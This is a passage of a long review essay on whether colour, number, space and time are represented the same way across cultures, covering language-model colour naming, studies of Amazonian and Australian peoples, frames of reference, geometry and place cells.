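Language models don't need CIELAB coordinates, because they are trained on what people write about colours. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) asked 39 models to choose English names for the 330 chips. The researchers described each colour in sRGB, the code that screens use for mixtures of red, green and blue light, and also showed images to the models that accept them. Larger models that had also been trained to follow instructions generally did better, and Google's Gemini 2.0 came close to English speakers. Many others did poorly despite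 being trained on vast amounts of English.

To test whether the models were only repeating what they had read, Imel and Zaslavsky gave four of them made-up words assigned to the chips at random. Each model saw a sample of these pairings and then labelled all 330 chips. A sample of its answers became the examples for the next round, much as one generation learns a language from another. The prompts called the sRGB values "features" and did not mention colour. Within about four rounds, the vocabularies became nearly efficient and more like human ones, as they had in an earlier experiment with people. Gemini reproduced the whole human range of complexity, while the other three settled on simpler systems.

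Imel and Zaslavsky infer that the models have a human-like bias towards efficiency, but two of their other results suggest that the models still depend on human conventions. All the models struggled with English colour names when given CIELAB coordinates, although these reflect perceived similarity better than sRGB does. Gemini also had trouble sorting circles when given numbers for the radius and the angle of a spoke, so the researchers had to show it pictures. They suggest that online text probably doesn't connect such numbers with visible features. By the same reasoning, Gemini's success with colours may depend on the many web pages that pair sRGB values with colour names, even if none of those pages contain the made-up words.

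Models that accept images also name colours differently from people. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the models agreed well with people on typical colours but much less on others. The models used 21 common terms instead of eleven, and gave the same colour different names on different objects.

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, examined how six models, five of them trained only on text, represent colour descriptions in several languages. The researchers compared the distances between embeddings across languages, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarity. Agreement averaged between 0.56 and 0.71 at the first stage of processing, and between 0.29 and 0.56 at the last. Agreement with CIELAB was much weaker, peaking at about 0.2 to 0.26 for English descriptions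 in the text-only models, in samples of 122 colours. So the models represent colours in partly the same way across languages without closely following how colours look to people. Loyola and colleagues attribute the early agreement to shared pieces of words and similar patterns of use. The descriptions came mostly from European languages, along with Chinese and Korean, so the agreement may partly come from borrowed words and translated texts. The unwritten languages of the World Color Survey could not have shared these in the same way.

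## Is number a universal concept or a cultural invention?

A person with no word for blue can still see that a blue chip differs from a green one. Number words may matter more than color words, because nobody can tell a heap of 19 nuts from a heap of 20 just by looking. English speakers can count them. Some languages have few number words or none, so researchers can ask whether people who don't count can still think of exactly 19 things. The answer depends on what "number" means, because only some of the ways people deal with quantities need counting.

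### Small sets, rough quantities and exact numbers

People can tell at a glance whether they are looking at two objects or three. Psychologists attribute this to *parallel individuation*, in which the mind tracks each object separately. According to Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow (2013), Carey holds that humans share this system with other animals and that it is precise only for sets of one to three.

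For larger sets, humans and many animals rely on the *approximate number system*, which compares quantities roughly without counting. A standard model treats it as a measuring instrument whose error grows with the quantity. When someone sees *n* things, the system produces a signal that averages *n* but varies from one occasion to the next, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of *w* · *n*. The number *w*, called the Weber fraction, is smaller in people who are more precise. When someone compares two sets, the errors in both signals combine. Discriminability *d* is the true difference divided by the combined error:

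*d* = |*n₁* − *n₂*| / (*w* · √(*n₁*² + *n₂*²))

If the errors follow a bell curve, the proportion of correct answers is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of *d*. For someone with a *w* of 0.15 comparing 8 with 10, *d* is 2 / (0.15 × 12.8), or about 1.04, which gives about 85% correct. For 16 against 20, the difference and the error both double, so the result is again 85%. For 19 against 20, *d* is only 0.24, and the person is right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a smaller *w*, neighbouring numbers still always become indistinguishable, but only at larger values.

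An *exact number* representation distinguishes a set of *n* things from a set of *n* + 1, however large *n* is.

Gordon's *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004) reports that infants who don't yet speak, monkeys, birds and rodents are all precise with very small sets and estimate larger ones. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* says that researchers think estimation is innate because of evidence from babies and other species, though education can sharpen it. The ability to estimate number is therefore probably universal among humans and common among animals, and the dispute is over whether exact number is universal too.

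### The Pirahã and the Mundurukú

Gordon tested the Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people of fewer than 200 in the Brazilian Amazon. He found that even their word for one, *hói*, meant something like "roughly one" or "small", though linguists had thought the language had words for one, two and many. Seven adults took part in eight tasks, and four men provided most of the data.

In most of the tasks, Gordon laid out nuts or batteries on his side of a stick, and the participant tried to lay out the same number of batteries on the other side. Participants did fairly well with two or three objects. When they copied a simple row, they were right about 75% of the time even with the largest sets, of up to ten objects. On some harder versions, their accuracy with the largest sets fell to zero. In another task, Gordon put nuts in a can, took them out one at a time, and asked after each whether any were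 left. Participants made more mistakes as the number of nuts rose, even among the smallest sets.

The Pirahã made mistakes, but their average answers nearly equalled the correct number, and the standard deviation of their answers was about 0.15 times the size of the set, roughly the same as for American students who are estimating. The Pirahã had therefore understood the task and were estimating about as precisely as the students. By the same model, someone with this precision would reproduce a set of five exactly about half the time and a set of ten about a quarter of the time.

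Gordon called the result a rare and perhaps unique case of strong linguistic determinism, the view that a language can prevent its speakers from having certain concepts. One of his own tasks makes this doubtful. When the batteries were unevenly spaced, people matched rows of seven to ten almost perfectly. Gordon thought the gaps divided the row into groups of two or three, which people could copy one at a time. Someone can produce an equal set this way without knowing how many things are in it.

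Michael Frank and colleagues returned to the Pirahã for *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008). According to the summary of their results in *Number without a language model* (Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues, 2011), the Pirahã made exact matches when they could easily pair each object in one visible row with an object in another, but not reliably otherwise. On this evidence, people without number words can make two sets equal but lack a way to keep the number in mind once the first set is out of sight. Number words provide that, so the term "cognitive technology" fits them.

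Pierre Pica and colleagues (2004) found a similar result with the Mundurukú, another people of the Brazilian Amazon. The Mundurukú language has expressions for numbers up to five, but speakers seem to use them approximately. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language with exactly twenty number words* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Mundurukú did better than chance at comparing large quantities, but made more errors as the ratio between the two quantities got closer to one. They also did worse with larger sets on tasks that required exact numbers.

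Neither study can separate the effects of language from those of the rest of daily life. The Pirahã, for example, trade without money and may seldom need to know whether there are seven or eight of something.

### Adults with money but no number words

Spaepen and colleagues studied people who lacked number words but lived in a society that uses numbers. The participants were four deaf adults in Nicaragua, aged 20 to 29, who could not hear Spanish and had never learned a sign language. They are called *homesigners* because they communicate with their families through gestures of their own. All four held jobs and could recognise banknotes and tell which was worth more. The researchers compared them with two deaf users of American Sign Language and four hearing Nicaraguans who had not been to school.

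The homesigners held up fingers to show how many things they saw. One held up nine fingers for a pen of ten sheep. When the researchers showed them cards with pictures of objects and set no time limit, they were always right for one, two and three objects, but right only 44% of the time for larger sets. In the matching tasks, they were right on 33% of the sets larger than three, compared with 91% for the unschooled hearing adults and 94% for the signers, who counted. Living in a numerate society is therefore not enough to give someone a grasp of exact large numbers, and lack of schooling doesn't explain the difference.

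In another experiment, a researcher put between 3 and 20 objects in a box, held up the matching number of fingers, and then either changed the number of objects or did something irrelevant, such as stirring them. When the number was unchanged, the homesigners repeated the researcher's gesture 97% of the time. When it had changed, they never repeated it, even if only one object was gone, and they nearly always changed the number of fingers in the right direction. So they understood that a set has an exact size that changes when objects are added or removed, but they had no reliable way to work out that size.

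Homesigners also grow up without a full language, not only without number words, and this broader lack may explain part of their difficulty. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* found that deaf and hard-of-hearing children with late or interrupted access to language had trouble keeping track of even small quantities, which infants can do.

### Australian children who did as well as English speakers

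The strongest evidence against a role for number words comes from *Numerical thought with and without words* (Butterworth, Reeve and colleagues, 2008), which compared English-speaking children in Melbourne with children who spoke only Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, two Australian languages with few number words. Anindilyakwa has words for 1 to 5 and for 10, 15 and 20, but according to slides by Butterworth, these words came from Macassan traders, serve ritual purposes, and are taught only in adolescence. The groups were small, with 12 children from the Anindilyakwa community and 13 from Melbourne.

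The children remembered how many counters they had seen, matched quantities across senses, and added quantities, and all the groups did equally well. Butterworth concluded that humans have an innate system for enumeration, and his team called number words "useful but not necessary", according to 6abc's *Researchers say numbers aren't needed to count*.

Equal scores don't settle the question, because children in both groups could have been estimating. They could also have remembered where the counters lay and put new ones in the same places, which gives the right number without knowing what it is. In *Verbal counting and spatial strategies in numerical tasks*, Butterworth and Reeve (2008) examined this second possibility in the same two language communities. Copying positions would not explain success at matching across the senses, since a series of sounds has no layout to copy, but estimation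 might.

### The limits of each person's counting

The studies so far compare people who differ in many ways besides their number words. *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* (Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi, 2022) avoided much of this problem by comparing members of a single society, the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. Their language, like English, can name any number by combining words (eleven is "ten-one"), but some adults know only the first part of the sequence while others can count indefinitely.

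Thirty adults took part in a matching task that required no number words. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's answers to find where they switched from exact matching to estimation. No one's switch point was reliably above the highest number they could count to. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues report that people who could count to about 20 and people who could count to 40 or more both did relatively well on the simple versions, and that the limit appeared as the tasks became more complex.

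Pitt and colleagues call this unambiguous evidence that language makes large exact numbers possible. That is somewhat too strong, because people who often deal with numbers probably both know more number words and are better at matching. But practice alone would probably produce only a loose relationship, with some people matching exactly well beyond the words they knew. A ceiling at each person's own counting range is what one would expect if they needed the words to do the task. The comparison also weakens the objection, mentioned in The Psychologist, that earlier groups may have been indifferent to exact numbers.

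The necessary tool may not have to be verbal. Gibson told Medical Xpress (2022) that fingers could replace words if they represent the numbers independently. But having fingers isn't enough. The homesigners held up their fingers to show quantities but never used them to keep track of objects they felt one after another, when it would have helped most.

The Awetý of Brazil count systematically on their fingers and toes. Their expression for five means roughly "hand together is complete", their expression for six refers to crossing to the other side, and their expression for twenty means "our feet are complete". An earlier description said the language had only five or ten number terms, but Da Silva Sinha and colleagues found that all the Awetý speakers who took the counting test reached 20 without hesitation. All of them said they could not count further in their language.

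The study gave 12 Awetý speakers 13 tasks covering rough comparison, counting, matching and subtraction, and gave 12 Brazilian Portuguese speakers the seven that suited both groups. In rough comparison, the average *w* was 0.24 for the Awetý and 0.19 for the Portuguese speakers. In the matching tasks with blocks in view, the Awetý were right 95% to 97% of the time. Estimation can't explain this, since someone with a *w* of 0.24 would match 20 blocks exactly only about one time in twelve. Their lowest score in any matching task was 87.5%, when they had to lay out a block for each knock they heard and the series of knocks came in random order of size.

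The researchers describe the two groups' performance as comparable, and no difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But groups of 12 are too small to show that the two performed equally. The Awetý average was slightly lower on all six exact tasks that both groups took. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit a difference between the groups than no difference, and all six fell in the range that statisticians conventionally call inconclusive.

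The study also does not test the claim that people can represent exact numbers only as high as they can count, because no task went above 20. Testing the Awetý with 25 blocks would test it, although many of them also know Portuguese number words and could use those. The study does show that it was wrong to generalise from the Pirahã and the Mundurukú to Amazonian peoples in general.

### How children might build exact numbers

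Carey's account explains how a child could arrive at exact numbers from systems that can't represent them. Parallel individuation can't represent seven because its limit is about three, and the approximate number system can't reliably distinguish seven from eight. In this account, the child also needs the counting list.

A two-year-old may recite the list "one, two, three, four, five" as a rhyme but hand over a random number of toys when someone asks for three. She then learns what "one" means, later "two", then "three" and sometimes "four", which name sets small enough for her to keep track of each object. Eventually she notices that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object to the set. If she assumes that this holds for the whole list, "seven" must mean one more than "six", and she can find out how many things there are by counting them. The order of the words now lets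 her represent exactly seven, which neither of her starting systems could do. In the terms used earlier, exact seven is a learnable new concept.

Much of the developmental evidence fits Carey's account. According to Hyde (2017), children distinguish larger sets only approximately before they understand counting, and afterwards they can reliably produce or identify a given number of objects. Schneider, Brockbank and colleagues (2022) gave matching tasks like those used with the Pirahã to American children aged three to five. Children who understood how counting produces a set of a given size were more likely to match sets exactly than those who knew only a few number words. But some of the children who understood counting still failed, so grasping that two sets are exactly equal may take longer than Carey's account suggests.

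Tsimane' children go through these stages later. Boni, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2022) report in *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* that the average American child learns the meaning of "one" at age two or three, and the average Tsimane' child at five or six. They tested 100 Tsimane' children and found that even those who had learned the counting list took time to understand how to use it. Children with more schooling did better. Some Tsimane' learn to count without school. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the unschooled adults could count fully, though no unschooled child aged three to eight could.

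The psychologists Rochel Gelman and Charles Gallistel defend the *nativist* view, which Spelke (2017) contrasts with Carey's in *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number*. Gelman and Gallistel hold that humans have an inborn, non-verbal way of counting, and that children learn number words by attaching them to numbers they can already represent. Butterworth agrees that the basic system is innate. Even critics such as O'Shaughnessy, Gibson and Piantadosi (2021) acknowledge in *The Cultural Origins of Symbolic Number* that the idea of inborn exact number is popular in psychology.

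Nativists can object that Carey's account is circular, because a child who notices that the next number word goes with exactly one more object must already understand "exactly one more". Carey can reply that the child needs this idea only for very small sets, where she can see each object, and then extends it along the count list. The reply works if children generalise from three or four cases, but it doesn't explain why they choose this generalisation over others that fit the same cases.

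Nativists can also argue that people who fail the matching tasks have the concept of number but lack a method for using it. The homesigners are the best evidence for this, since they knew that removing one object from a box changes the number even when they couldn't say what the number was. The history of counting also supports this view, because somebody must have invented the first counting list without one to learn from. That person presumably started by matching things one to one, perhaps with fingers, and the Pirahã experiments suggest that such matching is possible without number words.

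The evidence therefore favours a position between the two. People can probably understand that sets have exact sizes without learning to count, but representing a particular large number exactly seems to require a learned system. If people were born able to represent exactly 19, it would be hard to explain why Tsimane' adults switch to estimation where their own number words end. The system for representing large numbers exactly is a cultural invention, though nearly everyone can probably learn it.

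### Is there a universal number line?

People who use rulers tend to think of numbers as points along a line, with small numbers on the left. *Log or linear?* (Dehaene et al., 2008) argued that placing numbers along a line is a universal intuition. Mundurukú participants saw a line with one dot at the left end and ten at the right, and pointed to where other numbers belonged. On average, they spread the small numbers out and crowded the large ones together, as on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. On a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10, the number 3 is nearly halfway along, while on a uler it is less than a quarter of the way. Young Western children also compress the large numbers, and education gradually evens out the spacing.

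Núñez, Cooperrider and Wassmann (2012), in *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group*, point out that in 13 of the 35 Mundurukú test runs, people used mainly the two ends of the line. Averaging can hide this pattern. If everyone points to one end or the other, and more people choose the right end as the number rises, the average moves smoothly along the line even though nobody points to the middle.

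Núñez and colleagues ran a similar test with the Yupno of Papua New Guinea, who have number words beyond twenty and also count on parts of the body. Participants first had to show they understood the words for 1 to 10 by picking out the right number of fruits. The researchers then showed them a 22-centimetre line, described it as a path, and explained that 1 belonged at the left end and 10 at the right. They presented the numbers as spoken words, dots or tones.

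Of the 14 unschooled adults, ten failed to place 1 and 10 correctly in at least one of these forms, even after repeated instructions. People given the basic instructions who got the ends right typically put 1 at the left end and everything from 3 upwards at the right, with 2 going to either. Six Yupno with more schooling used the whole line, as did ten Californians. The high failure rate leaves some doubt about whether the unschooled adults understood what the researchers wanted. But if placing numbers along a line were a spontaneous intuition, the task should not have been so hard to explain to people who understood exact quantities such as seven fruits. Núñez and colleagues add that the earliest known drawings of number lines date from the 17th century, and that none of the mathematical diagrams on Babylonian tablets shows one.

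The direction of the mental number line is a separate question, and culture clearly affects it. According to Bender, Rothe-Wulf and Beller (2018), in *Variability in the Alignment of Number and Space Across Languages and Tasks*, the line runs from left to right for English speakers and from right to left for Arabic and Hebrew speakers, following the direction of writing. Some researchers still think everyone starts with a left-to-right line, partly because newborns have looked left when the number of dots they were shown decreased and right when it increased. Experimenters have reported similar biases in monkeys, chicks and fish.

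Pitt, Ferrigno and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial concepts of number, size, and time in an indigenous culture*, tested this idea with Tsimane' adults, many of whom read little. In the first experiment, 96 of them arranged five blocks on a board by the number of dots on each, and did the same with blocks of different heights. The experimenter put the middle block in place and handed over the others, so each person had to decide which end to start from. American adults always went from left to right. Tsimane' adults and American children aged three to five usually put the blocks in order, but were as likely to go one way as the other. Only the most educated Tsimane' showed any sign of preferring left to right.

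A second experiment with 60 other Tsimane' participants tested whether the mind represents all magnitudes on one common scale. They arranged cards by the size of a circle, the number of dots, or the age of something, usually bananas that ranged from underripe to rotten, along lines running left to right, up and down, and away from the body. Again they showed no preferred direction. A person who used a single mental scale should have arranged all three kinds of card in the same direction along a given line. Among the arrangements with a clear direction, this happened in only 42% of cases, compared with the 25% expected if people had chosen each direction at random. Number and size went the same way most often, in 80% of cases, perhaps because more things usually take up more room.

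Pitt and colleagues conclude that people associate quantities with space, but in no particular direction until they learn one from reading, counting and similar practices. They suggest that the results from newborns and animals may reflect something other than a number line, such as a difference in how the two halves of the brain process fine and coarse patterns. Their own tasks required people to put things in a row, so they show that the Tsimane' can order numbers in space, but not that they do so unprompted. The Yupno's task was harder because it required them to turn differences between numbers into distances. People seem to order quantities easily without much schooling, but they probably have to learn to space them along a line.

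## Do all people represent space in the same way?

When Tsimane' adults arranged blocks by number, they were as likely to start from the right as from the left. In some other communities, people hardly use left and right, even to say where a cup is on a table. They use a different *frame of reference*, the system of directions used to locate things. If people also think in the frame they speak in, Kant's claim that all humans share one form of spatial intuition needs at least some qualification.

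### Where is the fork?

*Can language restructure cognition?* (Majid, Bowerman and colleagues, 2004) explains the three main frames of reference with a fork and a spoon on a table. An English speaker might say that the fork is to the left of the spoon, which is viewer-centred because it depends on where the speaker is standing. A speaker of Arrernte, an Australian language, would say that the fork is north of the spoon, which is environment-centred. A speaker of Mopan, a Mayan language of Belize, would say that the fork is "at the nose of the spoon", which is object-centred because the direction comes from the parts of the spoon.

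The frames differ in what has to move before a description becomes false:

| Change | "Left of the spoon" | "North of the spoon" | "At the nose of the spoon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker walks to the opposite side of the table | Becomes false | Stays true | Stays true |
| Someone turns the spoon around on the spot | Stays true | Stays true | Becomes false |
| Someone turns the whole table around | Becomes false | Becomes false | Stays true |

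English speakers use all three frames, but they use "north" and "south" only for large distances, such as those between cities. Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, another Australian language, use compass directions at every scale and might warn someone about an ant on their "south leg". To talk this way, they have to know where north is at all times, even indoors, and remember the compass directions in scenes they have seen. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, use "uphill" and "downhill" in a similar way. The land around them rises towards the south, so "uphill" means roughly south even on a flat table.

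People who use the same frame of reference may still apply it differently. In a viewer-centred description, "the ball in front of the tree" can mean the ball nearer to the speaker or the one farther away. Bender and colleagues report that German speakers strongly prefer the nearer ball, while English, Norwegian, Chinese and Japanese speakers use both readings, in proportions that vary by language.

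### The rotation task

Stephen Levinson, Penelope Brown and their colleagues tested whether people also remember in the frame they speak in, using a task that requires no talk about directions. A person memorises a row of three toy animals on a table. Suppose the animals face north, which is to the person's right. The experimenter removes them, waits a little, and has the person turn 180 degrees to face a second table, so that south is now on the right. The person is then asked to set up the animals the same way as before. Someone who remembered them as facing right will make them face south, while someone who remembered them as facing north will make them face left. Both answers are correct, so the choice shows which frame the person used.

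Dutch speakers overwhelmingly kept left and right the same, while Tzeltal speakers mostly kept north and south the same. The same contrast appeared in other tasks. In one, people saw a card with a large dot and a small dot and later picked the matching card from four. Over 80% of Tzeltal speakers gave the environment-centred answer in at least six of eight trials. In a reasoning task, people saw a cube beside a cone on one table, turned round and saw the cube beside a cylinder on the other, then turned back and placed the cylinder where it belonged in relation to the cone. Dutch and Tzeltal speakers again differed in line with their languages.

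Majid and colleagues, who include Levinson, review such results from ten communities. Speakers of seven languages that favour the environment-centred frame also used it in the tasks. Speakers of Dutch, Japanese and Yukatek, a Mayan language of Mexico, favoured the viewer-centred frame both in speech and in the tasks. Gestures follow the same pattern. A Guugu Yimithirr speaker describing something that moved west moves his hand west whichever way he is facing, while an English speaker who saw something move from left to right moves her hand from left to right. Children don't seem to find the viewer-centred frame more natural. Tzeltal children use "uphill" and "downhill" to relate one object to another by the age of three and a half, whereas children in Western countries don't use "left" and "right" this way until about 11 or 12.

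Majid and colleagues conclude that language can restructure how people think about space. But the communities differ in much besides language, most obviously in that the Dutch and Japanese speakers lived in cities and the others in the countryside. Majid and colleagues doubt that city life explains the results, because they know of no mechanism by which it could and because the Yukatek speakers, who are rural, were viewer-centred. However, Le Guen (2011), in *Speech and Gesture in Spatial Language and Cognition Among the Yucatec Mayas*, notes that researchers disagree about which frame this community prefers, and argues from both gestures and speech that it is an environment-centred one. If he is right, the viewer-centred communities are all urban and the rest are all rural, so the comparison can't separate the effect of language from the other effects of living in a city.

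### Preferred and available frames

In *Turning the tables*, Li and Gleitman (2002) tried to produce the same differences without changing the language. They gave rotation tasks to English speakers in the United States and varied the visible landmarks. With suitable landmarks, English speakers also kept the animals' direction in the outside world. Li and Gleitman pointed out that infants and laboratory animals also change their strategy depending on nearby landmarks. They suggested that communities may come to talk about space in whatever way suits their surroundings, so how people think about space could produce how they talk about it.

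Levinson, Kita and colleagues (2002) replied in *Returning the tables* that Li and Gleitman had confused two frames of reference. If the experimenter puts a toy at the north end of each table, a person can make the animals face north by pointing them at the toy. The person has then used an object-centred frame and needn't know where north is. This is a good objection to the trials with a landmark on the table. Majid and colleagues add that the link with language remained when the researchers controlled the surroundings. Neither point shows that language is the cause, because holding the room constant doesn't remove differences in how people grew up.

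Both sides also had to deal with a limitation of the rotation task. Because it accepts either answer, it measures a person's *preferred* frame, the one they use when more than one would work. It can't show which frames are *available*, meaning the ones they can use when a task requires them. Similarly, right-handed people prefer to throw with the right hand, but that doesn't mean they can't throw with the left.

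Li, Abarbanell and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial reasoning in Tenejapan Mayans*, gave Tzeltal speakers problems with only one right answer. The speakers easily kept track of their own left and right when a task required it, and in some tasks they found this easier than keeping track of the surroundings. So they have a viewer-centred frame, although their language has no regular way of saying that a tree is to the left of a house. A study of children soon challenged this conclusion. Dutch children and children who spoke Hai||om, a Namibian language that favours the environment-centred frame, had trouble rebuilding small arrangements when they had to use the frame their language disfavours. In response, Li and Abarbanell (2018), in *Competing Perspectives On Frames Of Reference In Language And Thought*, presented five experiments in which speakers successfully used both frames.

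People may be able to use a frame of reference but find it takes effort. Majid and colleagues mention that Japanese speakers giving directions sometimes point correctly towards distant places, but often glance along the route and turn their shoulders first, as if working out each turn. Speakers of environment-centred languages point without hesitating. Language, or the way of life that goes with it, may therefore affect which frames people use easily, even if everyone can use all of them.

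### A different frame for each direction

A community may not have a single preferred frame of reference. Pitt, Carstensen and colleagues (2022), in *Different reference frames on different axes*, tested this with Tsimane' adults. In one task, a person touched one of five identical cups in a row, turned around, and touched the "same" cup in another row. Of the answers that fitted one of the frames, 71% were environment-centred when the row ran from left to right, but 76% were viewer-centred when it ran away from the person's body. Two thirds of the participants individually showed this shift. Averaging over both kinds of row would have hidden it, because the two results nearly cancel out.

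A lack of words can't explain the result, since 92% of those asked could name their left and right hands in Tsimane'. Pitt and colleagues propose that people use whichever contrast they find easiest to perceive or remember. Front and back are easier to tell apart than left and right. Young children confuse *b* with *d* much more than *d* with *q*, and macaques, rats and octopuses also mix up mirror images. People who read, drive and use taps get years of practice with left and right, while many Tsimane' adults get little. In the cup task, those with more schooling shifted less between frames. This account supplies the mechanism that Majid and colleagues thought was missing from explanations based on city life. It might also explain why, according to *Time and Space in Tzeltal*, Tzeltal speakers sometimes use "front" and "back" from their own point of view but not "left" and "right".

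The explanation is still tentative. Pitt and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether adults who are better at telling left from right are also more viewer-centred. Their results also don't rule out an influence of language. In a second experiment, 36 Tsimane' adults worked in pairs, with one describing the arrangement of a toy chicken and a toy pig to a partner behind a screen. Their speech shifted between frames in the same direction as memory had in the cup task, though less strongly, and mainly when they described which way the animals were facing. Habits of speech could have shaped memory, memory could have shaped speech, or both could depend on which directions are easy to tell apart.

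People can combine frames in a single movement. In *One Action, Two Reference Frames* (Pitt, 2025), 42 Tsimane' adults and 68 students at Berkeley took an object from one of 16 cups arranged in four clusters, turned around, and put it in the matching cup on another table. The most common Tsimane' response, at 48%, was environment-centred from left to right and viewer-centred from front to back, so someone who took the object from the far left would put it at the far right. Across all Tsimane' choices, 70% were environment-centred in the left-right direction and 67% were viewer-centred in the front-back direction. If people chose a frame for each direction independently, they would combine them this way about 47% of the time, close to the observed 48%.

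A quarter of the students' responses followed the same mixed pattern, although 58% were viewer-centred in both directions. The mixed responses are hard to reconcile with the view that people remember a location only in the frame of reference their language favours. Both groups mix frames in the same way, but they differ in how often they do it.

### Geometry without schooling

People who use different frames of reference could still agree about what a straight line or a right angle is, and Kant's argument depended much more on geometry than on words for directions. In 2006 Stanislas Dehaene, Véronique Izard, Pierre Pica and Elizabeth Spelke tested the Mundurukú, who have few words for geometry. Participants saw six drawings at a time and had to point to the one that lacked a property the other five shared, such as parallel lines. They chose correctly about two thirds of the time, compared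 with the one in six expected from guessing. American children did about as well, and American adults did better. The Mundurukú had most trouble when the odd one out was a mirror image of the others, which is consistent with the Tsimane' people's difficulty with left and right.

Drawings test only what people can see, but Euclid's geometry also concerns lines that never end. Izard and colleagues (2011) therefore asked Mundurukú participants about a perfectly flat surface. Most said that, given a straight line and a point beside it, one can draw exactly one line through the point that never meets the first line. When they saw two corners of a triangle and indicated the angle of the third, the three angles added up to about 180 degrees. They also adjusted their answers for a sphere, where some of Euclid's rules fail. Younger American children who had not studied geometry gave only some of the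 expected answers, so these intuitions seem to develop during childhood. They may be universal without being inborn, since every child learns to move around in a space that is very nearly Euclidean.

Whether other animals share these intuitions is less clear. Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2021) showed people and baboons six four-sided shapes, one of which had a corner out of place. French adults and kindergartners, and Himba adults without schooling, all found the odd shape much more easily when the others were squares, rectangles or other regular figures. The baboons learned the task, but regular shapes did not help them in this way, even after long training. The researchers suggested that humans encode shapes by exact properties such as parallel sides and equal angles, and that this might be unique to our species.

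A 2025 study of carrion crows has cast doubt on this. Philipp Schmidbauer, Andreas Nieder and a colleague trained two crows to find the odd one out among unrelated shapes. The crows could immediately do the same with quadrilaterals, and they did better when the quadrilaterals were regular. Crows and humans last shared an ancestor over 300 million years ago, and baboons are much closer relatives of ours. The advantage for regular shapes therefore probably evolved more than once, unless the baboons failed for reasons unrelated to geometry. Two birds are a small sample, and sensitivity to symmetry might explain part of their success, but the study shows that an animal can benefit from geometric regularity without language.

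### Maps in the brain

Neuroscientists have found some of the neurons that mammals use to keep track of where they are. In the early 1970s John O'Keefe discovered *place cells* in the hippocampus of rats. Each fires mainly when the rat is in a particular spot, so one cell might fire in a corner of a box and another near the middle. In 2005 researchers in May-Britt and Edvard Moser's laboratory described *grid cells* in a neighbouring region. Each grid cell fires at many spots, which form a pattern of equilateral triangles across the floor. The pattern persists in the dark, which suggests that the brain updates it from the animal's own movements.

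In *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map* (1978), O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel interpreted place cells in Kantian terms. They argued that the cells form an environment-centred map, and that an animal could not derive the map's framework from sensations because it needs the framework to arrange those sensations in space. Kant made a very similar argument about hearing a sound as coming from somewhere else. Later recordings from rat pups partly support the idea that the framework is inborn. When the pups first began to explore, at about two and a half weeks old, cells that signal the direction of the head already worked much as they do in adults. Place cells were active but less reliable, and regular grids appeared a few days later. Such an early start leaves little time for learning but doesn't rule it out.

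The cells support only part of what Kant said. He held that space belongs to our way of perceiving and not to things in themselves, whereas the experiments assume that the rat and its box really exist in space. He also took Euclidean geometry to be necessary, but the grid pattern becomes distorted when a rat explores a trapezoidal enclosure. It is also debatable which frame of reference counts as Kantian. O'Keefe and Nadel gave priority to a map of the environment, while Majid and colleagues cite Kant for the view that our idea of space starts from the body. Rats seem to use both frames. In an experiment Pitt describes, rats ran along zigzag paths, and a single population of neurons carried information about the path's location in the room, the rat's position on the path, and whether the rat was turning left or right.

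### Using space to think about other things

Some neuroscientists think that the brain reuses this machinery to organise things that aren't places, such as colours and sounds. A recent series of online experiments tested whether physical space helps people learn abstract patterns. The stimuli in each experiment formed a four-by-four grid. In one version they were places on a screen, in another they were sounds, and in a third they were shapes that varied in colour along one side of the grid and in spikiness along the other. Participants saw or heard four stimuli one after another and learned to sort these sequences into categories by the steps between stimuli. For example, the sequences in one category might step up and to the right, then left, then down and to the right.

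The experimenters then rotated the patterns, so that after a quarter turn the same category began with a step up and to the left. Of the 41 people in the spatial version whose answers were not random, 35 answered as if they recognised the rotated patterns. None of the 38 in the visual version or the 26 in the auditory version did. People in those two versions had learned to follow a single feature, such as spikiness, which was enough to get every answer right during training but didn't help after the rotation.

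Other participants first practised with places and learned which place went with each shape or sound. They could then recognise rotated patterns of shapes and sounds as well. Physical space thus helped them make a generalisation that people don't normally make. The finding may not extend to abstract thought in general, because rotating a pattern is a spatial operation, the kind of problem where thinking in terms of places should help most.

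## Do all people represent time in the same way?

Kant treated time, like space, as a form in which all humans experience things. Researchers who compare cultures have mostly studied how people map time onto space. English speakers talk about the past as behind them and the future as ahead, but draw timelines from left to right. When Tsimane' adults lined up bananas from underripe to rotten, they had no preferred direction. These differences in mapping don't show that people experience time itself differently.

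### Duration, order, lines and units

A woman cooking rice can sense *duration*, such as roughly how long the pot has been on the fire. She also knows the *order* of events, such as whether the water went in before the rice. She can do both without picturing the morning as a *line* with waking up at one end, or dividing it into *units* such as minutes, which have a fixed length whatever happens in them.

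Sensing duration does not require culture. In *The tangle of space and time in human cognition*, a 2013 review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Rafael Núñez and Kensy Cooperrider point out that organisms from amoebas to crocodiles track time on scales from microseconds to days. They argue that the mechanisms involved can't explain how people come to think about the past and the future, or about a thousand years.

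The philosopher John McTaggart also distinguished two ways of thinking about the order of events in 1908. The first is whether one event comes before or after another. If a storm came before a wedding, that stays true. The second is whether an event is in the past, present or future, which depends on when someone is speaking. A Saturday wedding is in the future on Friday and in the past on Sunday. A culture might picture these two kinds of order differently, as English speakers often do.

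### Where people put the past

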